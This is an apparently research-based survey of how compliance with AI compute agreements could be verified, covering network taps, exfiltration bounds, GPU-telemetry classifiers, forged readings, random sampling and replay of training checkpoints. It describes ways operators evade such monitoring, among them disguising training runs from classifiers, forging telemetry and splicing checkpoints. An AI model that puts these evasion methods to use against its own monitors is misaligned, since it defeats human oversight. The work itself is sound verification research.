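The taps would cost $885,000 in total, or $4.40 per monitored chip, with one programmable chip for every 1,300 or so AI chips. Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built from units of this type, cost about $9.3 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. The taps would add about 0.01% to that.

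The estimate relies heavily on its hundredfold margin, because Cankaya had no data on the real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre and names its make-up as an open question. The margin seems to cover image generators. In a test on H100s, one produced about 300 times as much output data per hour as a language model. But the 250-byte messages already inflate text about sixtyfold, if a token is four characters long, so images would exceed the estimate before the margin by a factor of only about five. It is harder to guess how much traffic large file transfers would add.

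If the traffic were 100 times heavier, the taps would still be cheap, but storing the traffic might not be. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Per chip, that is already about fifty times the price of the taps, though still a small part of the cost of the site. They call the estimate a pessimistic upper bound that better data handling could reduce by orders of magnitude. At the same price per drive, storing a year of traffic at 60 Tb/s would take over €4 billion worth of drives, nearly half the cost of Colossus 1. A prover would presumably keep much of this data anyway, or could regenerate it, and the agreement could require a shorter record.

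Storage links are the next most expensive to monitor. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s but uses them in short bursts, so recorders shared between units need only about 12% of the full capacity, or 3 Tb/s per unit. The parts would cost $35,000 to $60,000 per unit, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the unit's $12 million value. An appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%, which is roughly the total if the existing transceivers don't suit a splitter and new ones add $40,000. The taps would record a hash of all the traffic, and the prover would keep the data.

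Recording all the traffic between units isn't feasible, because one unit's links to the others can carry about 205 Tb/s, more than a quarter of a million times the expected traffic to the outside world. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and feeding the split signals into an optical switch, which passes one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a single recorder. As with random inspections, any link could be checked at any time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would take about $25,000 of equipment per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Moving the taps closer to the chips requires more taps and more replacement transceivers, which can raise the cost to as much as 1.5% of the unit's price.

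| Links | What a tap records | Equipment cost as a share of site cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site to outside world | Hashes of everything | About 0.01%, with 100 times the expected traffic |
| Chips to storage | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5%, or up to 0.75% with new transceivers |
| Chip to chip, optical | A random sample | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |
| Chip to chip, copper | Nothing, without help from manufacturers | No estimate |

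For a site with 200,000 chips, tapping the storage links would cost roughly $27 million to $47 million, and sampling the links between units would cost about $20 million. On these figures, the outside links are easily the best place to spend money first, and Cankaya recommends starting there.

The figures cover only the cost of parts. Physical protection, the trusted cluster and the staff who follow up failed checks could well cost more than $885,000 a year at a large site.

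Supply is also a problem for the links between chips. Sampling needs one optical switch per unit, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, or about 58,600 units. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and one forecast is for just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore proposes starting with outside links, then adding storage links over the following months or year and links between chips over several years.

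### Putting a limit on unexplained traffic

Even with a complete record, the verifier still has to decide whether the declared work would have produced the outputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how the verifier can limit the amount of information in the outputs that the declared work doesn't explain. All traffic passes through a device called an interlock, which commits to it in encrypted form. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can contain.

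The standard measure for this in information theory is surprise. If the permitted computation gives the observed token a probability q, the token contains −log₂ q bits of surprise. A token that the computation predicts with certainty contains none, and one with a probability of one half contains one bit. With no prediction, a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17 bits. The average surprise per token, multiplied by the number of tokens sent per second, gives an upper limit on how fast the results of undeclared work could leave in the model's answers.

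The proposal offers three ways to do the recomputation without exposing secrets. The prover can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can do it inside one that the prover controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. The proposal describes an architecture and sketches a plan for a prototype.

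The more exactly the verifier can repeat a computation, the tighter the limit can be. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group the work, so an honest rerun doesn't always give the same tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using another group's tests on an open model, that a careful check would leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. That is less than a hundredth of the 17 bits, but a site with 200,000 chips produces 400 million tokens a second at full capacity, so the remainder adds up to 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer and the site only answers users.

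The estimated leak of 0.1 bits per token is too large by Cankaya's own standard. Cankaya suggests, while admitting that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, that the verifier should be able to notice 0.1% of a site's output leaving secretly. A token takes 16 to 32 bits to write down compactly, so a leak of 0.1 bits per token could carry 0.3% to 0.6% of the output, whatever the size of the site. The estimated leak would have to shrink by a factor of three to six to meet the standard.

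There is a reasonable prospect of making inference reproducible. Many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same, and DeepSeek has released software that makes a large commercial model reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed. The prover would have to log enough detail for the verifier to recreate the conditions. Cankaya thinks the total could fall to around 100 bits a second if strict rules also governed everything else that leaves the site, but calls such numbers informed guesses at best.

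Cankaya and colleagues wrote a Python simulation and built no hardware. The simulation processed traffic at about 39 Mb/s, roughly one eight-thousandth of the rate their example of 100,000 chips would require. This gap is less worrying because other groups have run similar functions on real equipment at 100 Gb/s. The pieces still have to be combined and tested against a determined opponent. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

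### Traffic that no tap sees or reads

Hardware trends are making it harder to tap the links between chips. Nvidia already sells racks that connect 72 chips with copper cables, and a 576-chip version is on its way. Cankaya thinks one of the larger racks could train a model that counts as frontier today without sending any traffic between its chips over an optical link. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could fit inside one, and the optical links inside them have little light to spare for a splitter.

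In reply, Cankaya suggests relying more on the other two kinds of tap, because the training data still has to come from storage and the finished model still has to leave the building if anyone outside wants to use it. This works for undeclared models, but less well for extra, undeclared use of a model the prover has declared, because loading that model from storage looks normal. The taps on the outside links are then the only protection.

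Another option is to limit the speed of the links instead of recording their traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests such caps on the links between groups of chips, which could block training but still allow inference. Its experiments found that the caps do separate training from inference, and it describes network taps as a similar but more involved approach. A speed limit suits a rule against training, but it gives no evidence about what a permitted model is doing.

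The assumption that only prompts and answers cross the boundary fails when training spans several data centres. A commenter on the version of Cankaya's working paper posted to the forum LessWrong asked whether the proposal would have to forbid such training, since data leaving one site might go to an unmonitored one. As an alternative, the commenter suggested requiring every hash that leaves one site to match a hash that enters another monitored site.

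Encryption is a manageable obstacle. Cankaya writes that providers usually decrypt users' traffic before it reaches the data centre, while Cankaya and colleagues expect most of it to arrive encrypted and place their gateway just behind the point of decryption. If the traffic is still encrypted at the tap, the tap can hash it as it is, and the prover can keep the keys and give them to the trusted cluster after the session.

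The exception is hardware that hides the keys even from the operator. Nvidia is extending this protection to the links between its chips, although Google, Amazon and AMD don't encrypt theirs. Where the protection is available, the verifier would have to insist on unencrypted links. Customers who chose it because they don't trust the operator might object. Cankaya answers that taps protect them too, because an operator who took their data out of the building would leave a record. But the prover also has to store users' data for later checks, which Baker and colleagues consider a separate confidentiality concern, though one with several possible remedies.

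### Relying on a few devices

If one cheap sensor in a thousand stops working, the verifier loses a thousandth of its coverage, but a single compromised tap may lose it coverage of everything behind that link. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. A compromised tap could give the verifier forged hashes or spy on the prover's network.

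Stock exchanges have used comparable equipment for years. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, records trading traffic with 60 such devices, and regulators rely on timestamped records like these to catch traders who try to hide their activity. But existing devices that also rewrite traffic were designed for an owner who trusts them. Rival governments could hardly agree on a chip that both trusted, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope is unlikely to find.

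Cankaya and colleagues therefore have each side bring its own processors, so that neither has to trust a shared one. Plain glass splitters let each side see what the other's processors send. When the gateway needs random numbers to overwrite header fields, each side first commits to a number, then both reveal them and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can steer the result. The processors check one another, and the only shared parts are simple enough to inspect in a laboratory.

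Duplicating the taps is also cheap. Three complete sets on the outside links, from three different suppliers, would cost about $2.7 million in parts by Cankaya's figures, or 0.03% of the price of the site. A covert adversary would have to defeat all three without a single mismatch. This assumes that the three sets don't share a flaw, so three copies of the same device would achieve much less.

Nobody has settled what should happen when the devices disagree. A mismatch can come from cheating, a faulty part or a mistake in the evaluation software. Cankaya worries that a prover could always blame a malfunction, and also that false accusations could cause an agreement to collapse. The proposed remedy is to test extensively beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and to have a procedure for investigating the rest. Another LessWrong commenter doubts that this is enough, because the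 detector's false-alarm rate limits what any procedure could prove. No published test gives that rate for a complete system of taps and replays, so the comparison with cheap sensors can't yet include it.

The assumption that data can leave only through the outside links is just as important, but taps cannot enforce it. In the research that Cankaya surveyed, signals from isolated computers carried about 1,000 bits a second at three metres in a laboratory, and about 100 at seven metres. Secretly removing 0.1% of the output of a site with 100,000 chips would take at least 1.6 million bits a second. Guards, shielding and jamming could reduce the leakage further, but the estimate for the taps does not include their cost.

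Very short results are the exception. A computation may run for weeks and produce an answer of only a few words. Cankaya and colleagues concede that stopping every bit is probably futile. To guard against such a hidden workload, they say, the verifier needs separate evidence of how much computing the chips have done.

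## The case for a cheap sensor on every chip

A hidden computation with a very short result can get past every tap, but the chips still use electricity and time to run it. Nvidia GPUs already produce telemetry that software on the server can read at any moment, so a verifier who wants a sensor on every chip does not need to buy or install any. The verifier spends the money instead on collecting the readings and making sure they are genuine.

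*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) makes the fullest argument for putting a cheap sensor on every chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters on each chip once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip down. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters. At four bytes per counter, ten thousand chips would produce 360 kilobytes a second, or about 11 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The 200,000-chip site in Cankaya's estimate would produce 58 megabits a second, about a millionth of the traffic the taps there must handle.

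Finer readings slow jobs down much more. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with one that relies on Nvidia's tool for finding out why a program runs slowly. Using it makes a job take between 13 and 54 times as long, so nobody could leave it running in a working data centre.

The nine readings contain no code, training data or model weights, so the verifier could analyse them on its own computers instead of a trusted cluster. They might still reveal sensitive information, however. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second hold far less detail than those measurements, but a cautious prover might still worry about what a rival could learn from a year of them.

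### Why training takes three times the work

The second half of the case is that training leaves physical traces that are expensive to suppress. To answer a user, a language model needs only forward passes, in which the chips predict the next token from the text so far. A training step also begins with a forward pass, but the chips then compare the prediction with the real next token and work backwards through the model, layer by layer, to calculate how each weight should change.

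Most of the work in a layer is one multiplication, y = W·x, where x is the list of numbers coming in, y is the list going out, and W is a table of n weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs about 2n operations per token. The backward pass starts from g, which records how the error would change if each number in y changed, and it needs two products:

- Wᵀ·g, which carries the same information back to the layer before
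- g·xᵀ, which shows how to change each weight in this layer

Each product again uses every weight once and takes about 2n operations, so the backward pass takes about 4n and the whole training step about 6n, three times as many as the forward pass alone. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 420 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion. Updating the weights adds a few more, but the chips do that only once for a large batch of tokens.

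Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training on a given text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. An evader can shift the energy use or do less training, but can't remove the extra energy without giving up the weight updates, which are the purpose of training. An evader who trains more slowly needs more chips or more months for the same run.

However, the three-to-one ratio compares training and inference on the same number of tokens, and a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip has processed. Inference on three times as much text uses roughly as much energy as training. To use the ratio directly, the verifier would need another source for the amount of text, such as a tap on the outside links. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it.

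Rahman and Tajdari tested a related shortcut on an Nvidia H100. They measured how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, a figure that is usually high in training. Of 286 ways of running a model without training it, 101 fell inside the range for training. A snapshot of how hard the chip is working can't show whether it is training a model, so they turned to how the readings change over time.

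### Nine readings a second

The nine counters cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari recorded them during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of the runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. In the other 185, the chip was idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering.

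They cut the recordings into half-minute windows and computed 166 statistics for each, including averages, spreads, and how closely the power at one moment resembles the power a few seconds later. A random forest then classified each window as containing training or not. The forest consisted of 400 decision trees, each of which applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, and the trees' votes were combined. They trained the forest on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every run had been used for testing. They kept all the windows from one run together because otherwise the forest could have scored well just by recognising a run it had been trained on.

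The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly, flagging 98.9% of the training windows and 3.06% of the others. If the scores were Gaussian, those rates would imply a separation (d′) of about 4.2. In the thousand-rack example, a whole day of readings gave a separation of 4.7 for the $10,000 monitor and 1.8 for the $1,000 sensor. On this evidence, half a minute of free readings gives nearly as much separation as the $10,000 monitor gives in a day.

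The false-alarm rate would still be far too high if every flagged window on every chip raised an alarm. The forest gives each window a probability, so the verifier can lower the rate without retraining by raising the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more of the windows it should catch. The 3.06% also may not hold at a real site. Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user inference among the kinds of work they didn't test, and a commercial AI data centre spends most of the day serving many users at once.

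The classifier held up well on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight of the GPU models and tested on ordinary work on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time, whichever model was left out. A classifier trained on a single gaming or laptop card did much worse, and was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, but perhaps not from every new chip. All nine models came from Nvidia, so the classifier has not been tested on readings from Google's or Huawei's chips.

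Energy seems to matter less to these results than one would expect from the argument for measuring it. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy, one stage tests whether the chip is doing AI work, and a second tests whether that work is training. The second stage relies on patterns over time, which training produces because it repeats the same cycle. It ignores the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed because an evader could imitate those. Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy will become more important as evaders learn to hide other traces.

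### Disguises the classifier had and hadn't seen

Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise.

A disguise counts as seen if the classifier's training data include other runs that used it. The 98.2% comes from a test in which the disguises were usually seen. The harder test, on unseen disguises, removed one whole family of disguises from the training data, retrained the classifier on the rest, and measured how much of the missing family it caught.

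| Where the disguises come from | Detection by a classifier trained only on ordinary work | Detection when seen | Detection when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| Round 2 | 0–91% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Round 3 | 52–60% | 100% | 87–100% |
| Round 4, one chip | 19–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4, several chips | 72–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Round 5, evader knew the classifier | Not tested | 100% | 43–87% |

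A disguise is useless to the prover if the verifier already has examples of it. Without such examples, the classifier can miss disguised training completely, so a verifier who trained it only on ordinary work would have a false sense of security. The last column is the most relevant because a prover is unlikely to choose a well-known disguise. The classifier caught an average of 95.2% of unseen disguises over the first four rounds, and 92.2% over all five. Its detection rate stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families.

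The classifier did best on jobs spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6% of every unseen family. This is encouraging because any training run large enough for an agreement to restrict needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result to the data that chips have to exchange as they train, which gives the evader one more pattern to hide. None of the nine counters measures traffic on the fast links between chips, so if that explanation is right, the classifier must be detecting the exchanges through their effect on other readings. But all four multi-chip families date from round four, and no evader who knew the classifier tried to hide a multi-chip job from it.

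The round-five figures are the most worrying, and even they overstate how well the classifier does when an evader first attacks. It caught 43% to 87% of the unseen disguises, but only after training on other disguises by the same well-informed evader. When that evader first attacked, the previous round's classifier caught as little as 6% of one disguise. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing its classifier.

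Under a treaty, a prover might not need to steal the classifier. It will want to examine any monitor before letting it in, and Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier for others to attack. Even if the verifier kept its version secret, a prover with many chips could record its own runs, train a similar classifier and practise evading it. It seems safer to plan for an evader who knows roughly how the classifier works. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.06%, a sensitivity of 43% would correspond to a separation of about 1.7, slightly below that of the cheap sensor in the thousand-rack example.

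The verifier can also keep every reading, since a year of them fits on a single drive, and run each improved classifier over the old records. A prover whose disguise works today would have to worry about being caught two years later. That risk may matter more to a covert adversary than the initial detection rate, although late detection is less useful if the forbidden model is already finished.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a smaller study also presented at ICML in 2026, took a different approach to unfamiliar workloads. It recorded power on a single GPU, at a higher rate, and trained its verifier only on the training of Llama language models. The verifier then measured how far any other recording was from the Llama pattern. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to it. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were far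 from it. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

This suggests that the traces reflect the training method rather than the particular model, though Llama and Qwen are very similar in design. The method suits a prover who wants to show that a declared training run took place. It is less suited to catching a hidden run, because an evader only has to look different from Llama training, as almost any workload does. Kimpson's current probe instead learned permitted work and flagged everything else, so an evader had to imitate permitted work.

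### Estimating the amount of computation

Most proposed rules limit the size of training runs, for example to 10^26 operations, rather than forbid all training. A classifier that only detects training doesn't show whether a run exceeds the limit. In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate the number of operations from a chip's own readings, first on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer for hobbyists, and then on two V100s, data-centre chips once used to train leading models.

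The calculation starts from the energy the chips use above their idle level. It subtracts the energy that goes on anything other than arithmetic and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

operations ≈ (E − a·M − b·L − P·t) / e

Here E is the energy above idle, M the data moved between the chips and their memory, L the data sent over the link between the two chips, and t the duration. The constants a, b, P and e come from runs with a known number of operations. The V100 experiment used 88 configurations of a small language model, differing in width, depth, batch size and so on, with ten runs of each. The researcher fitted the constants on a random two thirds of the configurations, tested the estimate on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different splits.

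The estimate had a median error of 15.1% when it used all three signals (power, memory activity and link traffic). Removing link traffic made no difference, and using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%.

One likely reason is that the memory signal measures the share of time the memory is active, which is only a rough guide to how much data it moves. A formula with more constants can also fit the calibration runs better but do worse on new ones. Rahman and Tajdari reason that whatever works with nine counters will also work with more information. That is true in principle, since an analyst can ignore a signal, but it doesn't hold for every estimator built in practice. Before adding a second kind of sensor to every chip, a verifier should check that it improves the answer on workloads not used for calibration.

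A small neural network, using features from all three signals, reduced the error to 10.4%. It isn't clear whether the gain came from the extra signals or from a more flexible formula, because there was no network that used power alone. The network was also the easiest estimator to mislead. The strongest disguise raised its median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of almost 1.7 × 10^26 operations would appear just below a limit of 10^26. The verifier could investigate every run estimated above 0.59 × 10^26, but that would include many honest runs.

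Another disguise could work without affecting the estimate. It caused the software that decides where one run ends and the next begins to misplace those boundaries, which split the run's total. The verifier could avoid this by adding up everything a chip does in a month, but that would mix forbidden training with permitted work. Here too, the researcher acted as both prover and verifier, and excluded any disguise that more than doubled the chip time a run needs. A determined prover might accept a larger increase or find a better disguise.

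The mean error on the Jetson was 4.5% across 21 configurations, and leaving out one of the two signals hadn't obviously helped predict the results on the V100s. Means and medians aren't directly comparable, but moving from one tiny computer to two old data-centre chips doesn't seem to have improved the estimates.

The step to a real site is much larger. Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used eight chips in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. Their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours, so an average run lasted less than three minutes, while a leading training run occupies thousands of chips for months. A long run would give the verifier many more readings. It would also involve slower links between servers, and nobody has tested how those links affect the readings when training is disguised. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that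 scale because the chips have to exchange so much data, which is plausible but untested. They also tested only disguises written in PyTorch, the standard software for AI models, and not ones that use the evader's own low-level code.

### A hundred thousand chips that already report

At least the readings can already be collected at scale. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence service in 2025 and said on 30 November 2026 that it covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, as Epoch AI estimates, that is under 1% of them. It is still more than ten thousand times the number of chips in Rahman and Tajdari's largest server.

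The customer installs a small program on each server. It sends power, temperature, utilisation and error readings, and data on the links between chips, to an Nvidia service. Nvidia's technical introduction describes the program as a tool for maintaining expensive hardware, with alerts when a chip overheats or sits idle. The program can't change anything on the server, and its code is public, so customers can check what it collects. It costs them nothing, which fits the claim that the readings are nearly free.

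Use of the tool was voluntary at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. In the November statement, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to combat smuggling. Customers can use it to show the identity and location of their chips when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, audits them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, connects the requirement with new US rules on remote access to chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for companies that don't comply.

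Fleet Intelligence doesn't verify compliance with a treaty, and nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that it is meant to distinguish training from inference. Confirming that a chip is in the right building doesn't show what it is computing. The readings also go to an American company, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept as a neutral verifier.

The service also doesn't fully protect its readings. The program collects signed evidence that nobody has tampered with a chip's firmware (its built-in control software), and Nvidia checks this evidence daily or on demand. But this works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100 and H200. Nvidia mentions signatures only for the firmware evidence, not for the power and temperature readings, so a customer might well be able to alter those on the way out.

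### Forged readings

The main objection to this approach is that readings are worthless if the prover can forge them. Disguising a workload requires making the chips behave differently, but forging readings takes almost no effort. The prover replaces the software that reads the counters, and every chip then appears to be serving users, whatever it is really doing.

Rahman and Tajdari accept this objection, but it has little force for one of the two kinds of evader they distinguish, a customer who rents chips from a cloud company. The customer controls only the programs that run on the chips, while the company controls the server and can trust its own readings. A cloud company that wants to know whether its customers are training large models could use such a classifier today.

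An agreement between governments has to deal with an operator that owns the hardware and all the software on it. For this case, Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on protected hardware. The verifier must read the counters by a route that the operator can't interfere with. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh number from the verifier each time, so that the operator can't resend old, innocent readings. The monitoring software must also prove when it starts that it is the agreed version, because an operator could otherwise swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

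The 98.2% is therefore what the classifier could achieve with a chip's own readings if somebody built this protection. If an operator can forge the readings, the classifier's sensitivity could be zero on every chip at once. The protected hardware doesn't exist yet, and its cost should be included in the price of every "free" sensor.

An independent meter could make forgery harder, since the readings would have to agree with it. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with a household smart plug. During ordinary work, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every additional watt the chip reported. Four families of disguise also made the CPU work much harder, which the plug detected but the GPU's counters missed. The rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. However, a forger who keeps the total right can still lie about what the power was used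 for.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that a verifier can use without trusting the server or the chip. Their method runs computations on the chip and measures how long they and their memory accesses take. These timings change if other work is competing for the processor or filling the memory. The researchers found that the changes reveal meaningful patterns of use without trusted firmware or counters from the manufacturer. The signals indicate how heavily somebody is using the chip, but a verifier needs more than that to recognise training, and the researchers present them as a complement to future safeguards.

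## The case for cheap screening with costly checks on a sample

Rerunning a job on a trusted cluster gives much stronger evidence than telemetry, but nobody could afford to rerun every job. A verifier can combine the two by recording or screening every job at low cost and rerunning only a few, some flagged by that first step and the others chosen at random.

Cankaya sums up the approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* had already suggested looking for cheaper, rougher tests of training runs that could trigger a full check when something looked wrong.

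### Why flags are not enough

If the verifier checks only what the screen flags, a prover who knows what sets off the screen can avoid every check. Rahman and Tajdari gave an evader a copy of their classifier to run beside the hidden job. The evader trained whenever the copy put the probability of training below 30% and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Another tactic was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Tactics like these explain why the classifier caught as little as 6% of one disguise before Rahman and Tajdari retrained it.

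A prover could also rehearse attacks in private, and Cankaya expects it to use an attack on the real system only after the attack has worked reliably on a replica. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that retraining the classifier won't help if the operator can manipulate the readings.

If the verifier chooses records at random, and only after the prover has committed to them by handing over their hashes, the prover can't learn in advance which ones will be opened. Baker and colleagues warn that drawing the sample while the work is still running might let the prover change its behaviour in response. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, because the prover has to commit without knowing which tests its records will face.

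### How many records to check

Suppose a share v of the records breaks the rule, and the costly check exposes such a record with probability p. One random draw then exposes a violation with probability v·p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − v·p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the verifier sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v·p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the answer is close to 3/(v·p) when violations are rare.

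| Share of records in violation | Records needed, perfect check | Records needed, check that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. Cankaya assumes that a site with 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. A sample of 3,000 requests covers one in 5.7 million, yet it would very probably reveal a violation that affects 0.1% of the day's requests.

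However, 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million requests. If the prover needs only 1,000 forbidden answers a day, the verifier has to open about 51 million records for the same 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling therefore limits large-scale cheating but is poor at finding a few bad records, so flags are still useful.

Cankaya favours small records, such as a single pass through the model instead of a whole conversation, because each check costs less and the verifier can afford more of them. The records should also be similar in size. Otherwise, a prover could put all its forbidden work into a few enormous jobs, which would be a tiny share of the records but a large share of the computing. The agreement could cap the size of a record, or the verifier could sample records in proportion to their declared computing.

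A check that works half the time needs only twice as large a sample as a perfect one, provided its failures are independent. A larger sample won't help if a disguise evades the check every time, because the probability of detection, p, is then zero for the disguised records.

### Rerunning an answer

The leading candidate for the costly check is replay, in which the trusted cluster reruns a declared job and compares the result with the recorded one. The verifier may not trust the AI chips that rerun the job, so Cankaya proposes keeping the recorded result from them. A small, simple device sends the chips only the inputs and compares the results itself. Without access to the recorded result, a compromised chip can pass only by doing the computation.

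Rounding can make a rerun differ from the original even when no one has cheated, because the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add up millions of numbers, in an order that can change from one run to the next. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

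Baker and colleagues list several other causes. Many systems choose words partly at random, so the prover has to record the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Some models send each request to one of several specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on what else is in the batch. When it does, the verifier has to rerun the whole batch.

For Cankaya, an exact replay requires the prover to avoid operations whose order is left to chance, and to log five things:

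- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip, because ordinary processors can emulate that chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

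Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that making computation reproducible slows it only a little. Cankaya argues that exact replay needn't slow the original work at all. DeepSeek's reported loss of speed is small, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that also runs reproducible software, reportedly puts its loss at about 5%. These figures come from organisations describing their own systems, and another company's software might lose more speed.

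Replays can be very inefficient and still use little of the site's computing. If the verifier reran 3,000 of the 17 billion daily requests, and each rerun took 10,000 times as much computing as the original, the reruns would total under 0.2% of the site's work.

For the same reason, zero-knowledge proofs may be more practical than they look. Cankaya starts from a published system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rule. Cankaya expects a model a hundred times larger to need ten times as many GPUs, but this extrapolates from small models to much larger ones. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet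 reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

### Rerunning a piece of training

Training is harder to replay than a language model's answer to a request, which takes seconds and leaves a record of a few pages of text. A training run is one continuous calculation that lasts for months, and repeating it would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier can only rerun pieces.

In the method that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapts from Jia and colleagues, the prover saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. It starts from the first of each pair, trains on the recorded data, and accepts the record if the result W′ is close enough to the second checkpoint W:

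‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences, which accumulate during training. It also lets a forger get away with small discrepancies, and later researchers found ways to fool the original version of the test. Google DeepMind has since trained a large model on fully reproducible infrastructure, as Baker and colleagues note, so the tolerance could perhaps be very small. The prover also has to keep every checkpoint, each of which may take up terabytes, until the verifier has made its choice.

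Random replay is also bad at finding a splice, in which the prover joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. If a record has 1,000 segments and one false join, replaying ten segments at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running cheap tests on every segment. One checks for an abrupt jump in the weights, and another checks whether the model has memorized its most recent training data best, as it should if the run is genuine. These tests can catch splices that random replay would probably miss, although experiments on them are still limited.

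A prover can also cheat in the code, by submitting a "training" program that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. A replay would match perfectly, because the program does produce those weights, so the verifier has to examine the code as well as its output. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model generates much of its own training data as it goes. One of the best defences against forged records is to make the prover train on its data in a random order, and the prover can't do that with data that don't exist yet.

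### Three thousand flags a day

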